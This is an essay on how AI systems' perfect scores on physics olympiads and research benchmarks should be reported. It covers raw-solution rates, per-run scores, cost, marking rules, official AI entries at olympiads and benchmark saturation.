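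Two agents can both look perfect on a question even when one's raw solutions are wrong much more often than the other's. This can happen if each agent merges four raw solutions and fails only when all four are wrong. If agent A's raw solutions are wrong 25% of the time, agent B's are wrong 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, A fails on about 0.4% of attempts and B almost never fails.

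If the question is two units harder on the Rasch scale, the raw error rates rise to 71% for agent A and 28% for agent B. Agent A then fails on 26% of its attempts, and agent B on 0.6%.

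## What should be reported alongside a perfect score?

Publishing the success rate of the raw solutions for each sub-problem would reveal differences between agents that merging hides. The solutions already exist and only need marking, but that is considerable work. Huang's five runs produced more than 400 raw solutions on top of the 200 final answers. A program could reduce the work by picking out the sub-problems where raw answers disagree, although it would miss right answers reached by wrong reasoning.

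A more serious difficulty is that "raw" doesn't mean the same thing for every system. Huang compares the agent's merging with the way Google's Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy work. One call to such a system may already return a merged answer, which would raise its raw success rate even if the attempts behind it were no better. The rates are therefore more useful for finding which physics a system gets wrong than for ranking systems from different companies.

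Developers should also publish the score of every run. An average of 29.7 over ten runs could mean that three runs lost a point each or that all ten lost 0.3. The system would have full marks in seven runs in the first case and in none in the second. Publishing every run prevents a developer from reporting only the best one. When Zhao and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly on the 2026 IPhO paper, it averaged 26.75 points, with 2.5 points between its best and worst runs. Reporting only the best run would have overstated its usual score by about a point or more.

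A report should give the time and cost of a perfect score, so that readers can judge who could afford to repeat it and whether it took unusually heavy computation. Huang reports neither, and because Google DeepMind provided computing credits, even Huang's own bill might not show what others would pay. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 research problems and published both the tokens used and the price. Both are necessary because an agent that uses more tokens can still cost less. The agent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 1,026 million tokens for $37, and the one with GPT-6 Astra used 37 million for $116. The price also depends on the payment plan. Two rounds of tests with GLM 5.3 cost $180 on a subscription but would have cost $683 at the standard rates. Prices also change quickly, so a report should include the number of calls to the model as well.

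Finally, the same runs can be used to report a range of scores under strict and lenient readings of the marking scheme. This would take almost no extra work, because the marker has already made the decisions. But there is no natural limit to how strict a reading can be, and companies would probably quote only the top of the range. A list of disputed lines, with the points at stake and the runs affected, would be harder to misuse. Huang doesn't say how many of the agent's solutions left out the limits in D.4, but has published all the final solutions, so anyone can count them.

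### A specimen report

For Huang's agent, a full report might look like this:

| Entry | Result | Already published? |
|---|---|---|
| Exam | IPhO 2025 theory paper, with three errors corrected before the runs | Yes |
| System | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, merging two or four raw solutions per answer | Yes, with code and prompts |
| Preparation | Text copied by hand, figures cropped, one sub-problem at a time, no web search | Yes |
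| Possible contamination | Model released seven months after the exam | Yes |
| Runs with full marks | 5 out of 5 | Yes |
| Correct raw solutions | 15 out of 20 in C.2 and 15 out of 20 in C.3, with no table for the other sub-problems | Partly |
| Same model without the agent | 27.30 and 29.45 in two tests with descriptions of the figures | Partly, by others |
| Time and cost | Seven calls per answer on the clock problem, total time and price unknown | Partly |
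| Marking | By hand, with no second marker named | Partly |
| Range of scores | From 29.3 or lower up to 30 | No, but the reasons for it are public |
| Best contestant | 29.2, under the uncorrected scheme | Yes, by others |
| Same agent, unchanged, on a new exam | Unknown | No |

Most of the missing entries would be easy to fill in. Qiu and colleagues scored their model with and without the agent, and Chandra and colleagues published costs for each of theirs. The most valuable missing entry is the last one, because Huang designed the agent while this exam was available.

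### Who marks, and by what rules

If markers fix their rules in advance, they can't decide after reading a solution that a missing line doesn't matter. One page of rules would probably be enough for an IPhO paper, covering drawings described in words, skipped steps and results that the question doesn't ask for. Huang doesn't say whether the decision about D.4 came before or after the runs.

Markers can't foresee everything, though. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then consulted the experts who had supplied the problems and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the final runs, they also noticed that two questions didn't specify a convention, and accepted the agents' choices. Rules against changing the marking would have preserved these mistakes, so it would be better to allow changes and publish the score before and after each one.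 Chandra and colleagues give only the corrected score, so readers can't tell how many of Astra's points depend on the changes.

Mixing a model's solutions with students' scripts would show whether markers are more generous when they know a machine wrote the answer. The olympiad would have to release the scripts, and someone would have to translate and type them. Markers might still recognise the model's solutions, since few students describe a sketch in words instead of drawing it. A small version would be practical, with two physicists marking typed copies of the ten best students' scripts and five of the agent's, all against the corrected scheme. This would also show what Tong Pengyu's score of 29.2 becomes after the corrections.

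If the olympiad's own examiners marked the model's solutions during the competition, they would apply the same scheme to the model and the students, and the official solutions would not yet be public. One AI entry would add little to the work of marking more than 400 scripts, but five runs from each of five companies would add about 6%.

Moderation is harder to arrange because a model has no team leader to argue for points. In 2024, IPhO appointed three Board members to hear appeals after moderation. A company's employees could argue for its model, but they would have the same interest in the result as a team leader. If nobody argued for it, the model would face stricter marking than the students.

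The *Statutes of the European Physics Olympiad* let students who appeal discuss their marks with the graders for up to five minutes per problem, and let the graders lower a mark if they find a major mistake. An examiner could also question a model this way, for example by asking why the force in C.2 points inwards to learn whether the minus sign was a slip. But the question might point the model to the error, so any points should depend on what it had already written.

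### AI entries at other olympiads

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AI companies and participants disagreed about what counted as official marking. Google DeepMind put "officially" in the title of its gold-medal announcement, which Huang cites. *IMO 2025* (2025), a first-hand account, calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best". It objects that consulting a couple of individual graders is very different from marking through channels that all the officials endorse. It proposes that someone outside the AI companies set the test conditions and publish them. Particle News' *google and openai claim unofficial gold at math olympiad prompting benchmarking debate* reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, accepted that a correct proof is valid whoever writes it, but said the contest is not an AI benchmark.

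A year later, companies described a closer relationship with the organisers. In The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, the Chinese company Xiaohongshu says it earned its perfect score under the IMO's "official judging process". 钟 (2026) reports in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* that Huawei took part at the organisers' special invitation and used an agent optimised for competitions rather than a general model. That detail still matters, because official marking can establish that the solutions were right, but not whether the product a customer uses could have written them.

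The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest, allowed AI entries as an experiment in 2025. IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025) record that one company took part on site, under supervision and at the same time as the students. Four others took part remotely, and the organisers couldn't be sure how much people had helped their systems. Results could not be announced for one week. Delegates complained repeatedly about the lack of transparency. Mexico and Canada asked how much the companies were paying and didn't get a figure. A solid majority said they were "mostly okay" with the plan for that year, on the understanding that this didn't mean they supported future AI contests.

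The IOI's scientific committee said it would strongly prefer companies to bring their hardware to the contest, where the IOI could monitor it and enforce limits. It wanted no interference with the students' contest and no opportunity for human help or leaked problems. It also warned that AI entries would create extra work and should be allowed only if they benefit the IOI very significantly.

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence has different rules for 2026, set out in its *AI Model Track*. Participation is fully remote. Sponsors can enter two models for free and other organisations can enter one, and each additional model costs €25,000. All models appear on one leaderboard, so a company can't enter several and show only the best. But organisations that enter can also nominate a member of the jury, subject to approval, which makes the jury far less independent than the arbiter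 proposed after the 2025 IMO.

The IPhO doesn't seem to have published any rules for AI entries. In its statement in Qianlong's article, the Secretariat calls 2026 the first time that generative AI models successfully took part in the theoretical competition, but it doesn't describe the conditions. The IOI committee's proposal would suit the IPhO best, because supervision on site deals with both leaks and human help. It would take more work at the IPhO than at the IOI, though, because physicists have to read every solution, while IOI programs are tested by computer.

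### Problems with less guidance

The European Physics Olympiad has the same syllabus as the IPhO and the same theory format of three problems in five hours. One of its stated aims is to promote creativity in physics. Its problems are usually much shorter than the IPhO's and have fewer sub-problems, so contestants must find more of the intermediate steps themselves.

Part C of the clock problem, which the IPhO paper divides into five sub-problems, shows how much difference this could make. A European-style version might describe the machine and ask only for the greatest energy it can gain from a given change in pressure. The solver would get no hint to hold the block against a stop and find the net pull, which is the step that shows that the pull is outward.

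Past European Physics Olympiad (EuPhO) exams are free to use, and the best of the fourteen models tested by Zhao and colleagues scored only 23.6 out of 30 on the 2025 exam. The marking is harder because contestants' methods vary more, so the committee that writes the problems also grades them. The problems also have fewer sub-problems, so a model can lose a large share of a problem's marks through one wrong idea. Scores will therefore vary more, and researchers will need more runs.

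They could also remove the guiding questions from an IPhO problem and give both versions to the same model. The physics would be the same, so the difference in points would show how much the guidance helps. But the shorter version would need a new marking scheme, and a model trained on the official solution could reproduce the steps without the guiding questions.

### Research problems

Harder problems also leave room for top scores to differ. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* reported that models could not solve most of its research-level problems. In October 2026, Chandra and colleagues published results for 50 new research-level problems. The team had asked specialists for the hardest problems they could devise in their fields, with answers that were unpublished, easy to check and hard to guess.

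One problem concerns the Page time of a black string, a black hole extended along an extra dimension. The Page time is roughly when the radiation from a black hole starts to carry information out. Researchers had published a similar calculation for five dimensions, but this problem is set in four. The solver has to find the earlier paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care near points where they break down. The problem took one of the original researchers about a day. Two of the weaker agents used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them.

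| Model in the agent | Solved with web search, out of 50 | Solved without web search, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. The one it missed asks for the differential equation behind a given curve. No other agent solved it, and the official solution depends partly on a play on the wording. The test can still separate the weaker agents, but it is close to saturated for the top two. In a single run, those two differed on three problems, all in Astra's favour. If they were equally good, three differences would all favour the same agent one time in four.

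So a test with definite answers can saturate even when its problems come from current research. Ansari and colleagues reached the same conclusion about older physics tests after correcting them. Harder sets also take a lot of work to replace, because specialists could need up to about a day to solve each problem, or ten working weeks for 50. A set loses much of its value once its problems and answers are public, and these 50 problems are already online.

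One could instead keep only the problems that current models fail. Chandra and colleagues chose not to, because they wanted problems typical of research. Selecting for failure is also especially likely to keep faulty questions, because a model will seem to fail any question whose official answer is wrong.

Although agents can do these calculations well, Chandra and colleagues know of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an autonomous agent. Agents have, however, solved important open problems in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues point out that a physicist reaches a calculation with a checkable answer only late in the work, after constructing a theory, asking a good question about it and turning that question into something that can be calculated. In their experience, agents are bad at switching to a simpler but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. When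 asked for new problems, agents tend to focus on details that people find uninteresting.

This explanation fits the contrast with mathematics, where a famous conjecture already states exactly what to prove. But Chandra and colleagues say it rests on their own experience and conversations, which they can't quantify. Agents also gained these abilities only in the past few months, so there may not have been enough time. To test the explanation, researchers could ask agents and physicists to propose research problems, then have specialists rate them without knowing who wrote which. Specialists often disagree about what is interesting, so the test would need many raters, and its result would be much less precise than a score out of 50.

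### Experiments

A model could analyse measurements supplied from an experimental exam without needing apparatus, but this might be no harder for it than theory. Huang cites a study of the astronomy olympiad in which language models scored 88.5% in data analysis and 85.6% in theory.

A better test would make the system decide what to measure. In the 2025 experiment with steel balls and sand, it would have to choose the heights, the number of repetitions and a way to measure a crater with an uneven rim. A person could carry out its instructions exactly as written, using only the students' kit and a few hours per run. That person might level the sand between drops without being told, so they should record every decision that the instructions leave open. Laboratory robots would remove this problem but cost much more. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*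 (2026) says that AI is already running lab experiments, so such a test may soon be less unusual.

### Should reports still include human percentiles?

Once a system outscores the best contestant, its percentile can't rise any further, even if the system improves. The percentile also depends on how many students took part. First place was the top 0.25% in 2025, when there were 406 contestants, but the top 0.5% in 2024, when there were 197. These are good reasons to drop the percentile.

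A reason to keep the medal comparison is that "30 out of 30" alone doesn't show how hard the exam was. However, Zhao and colleagues don't award medals to models on national exams, because countries select and reward their contestants differently.

The public needs the students' scores more than the percentile. Researchers could report that the agent scored 30 on a corrected version of an exam on which the best of 406 students scored 29.2 and the 37th-best theory score was 20.8. Readers could then see how hard the exam was for very good students, without the agent being ranked in a contest it didn't enter. For systems that score below the best student, a rank with a range is still useful.
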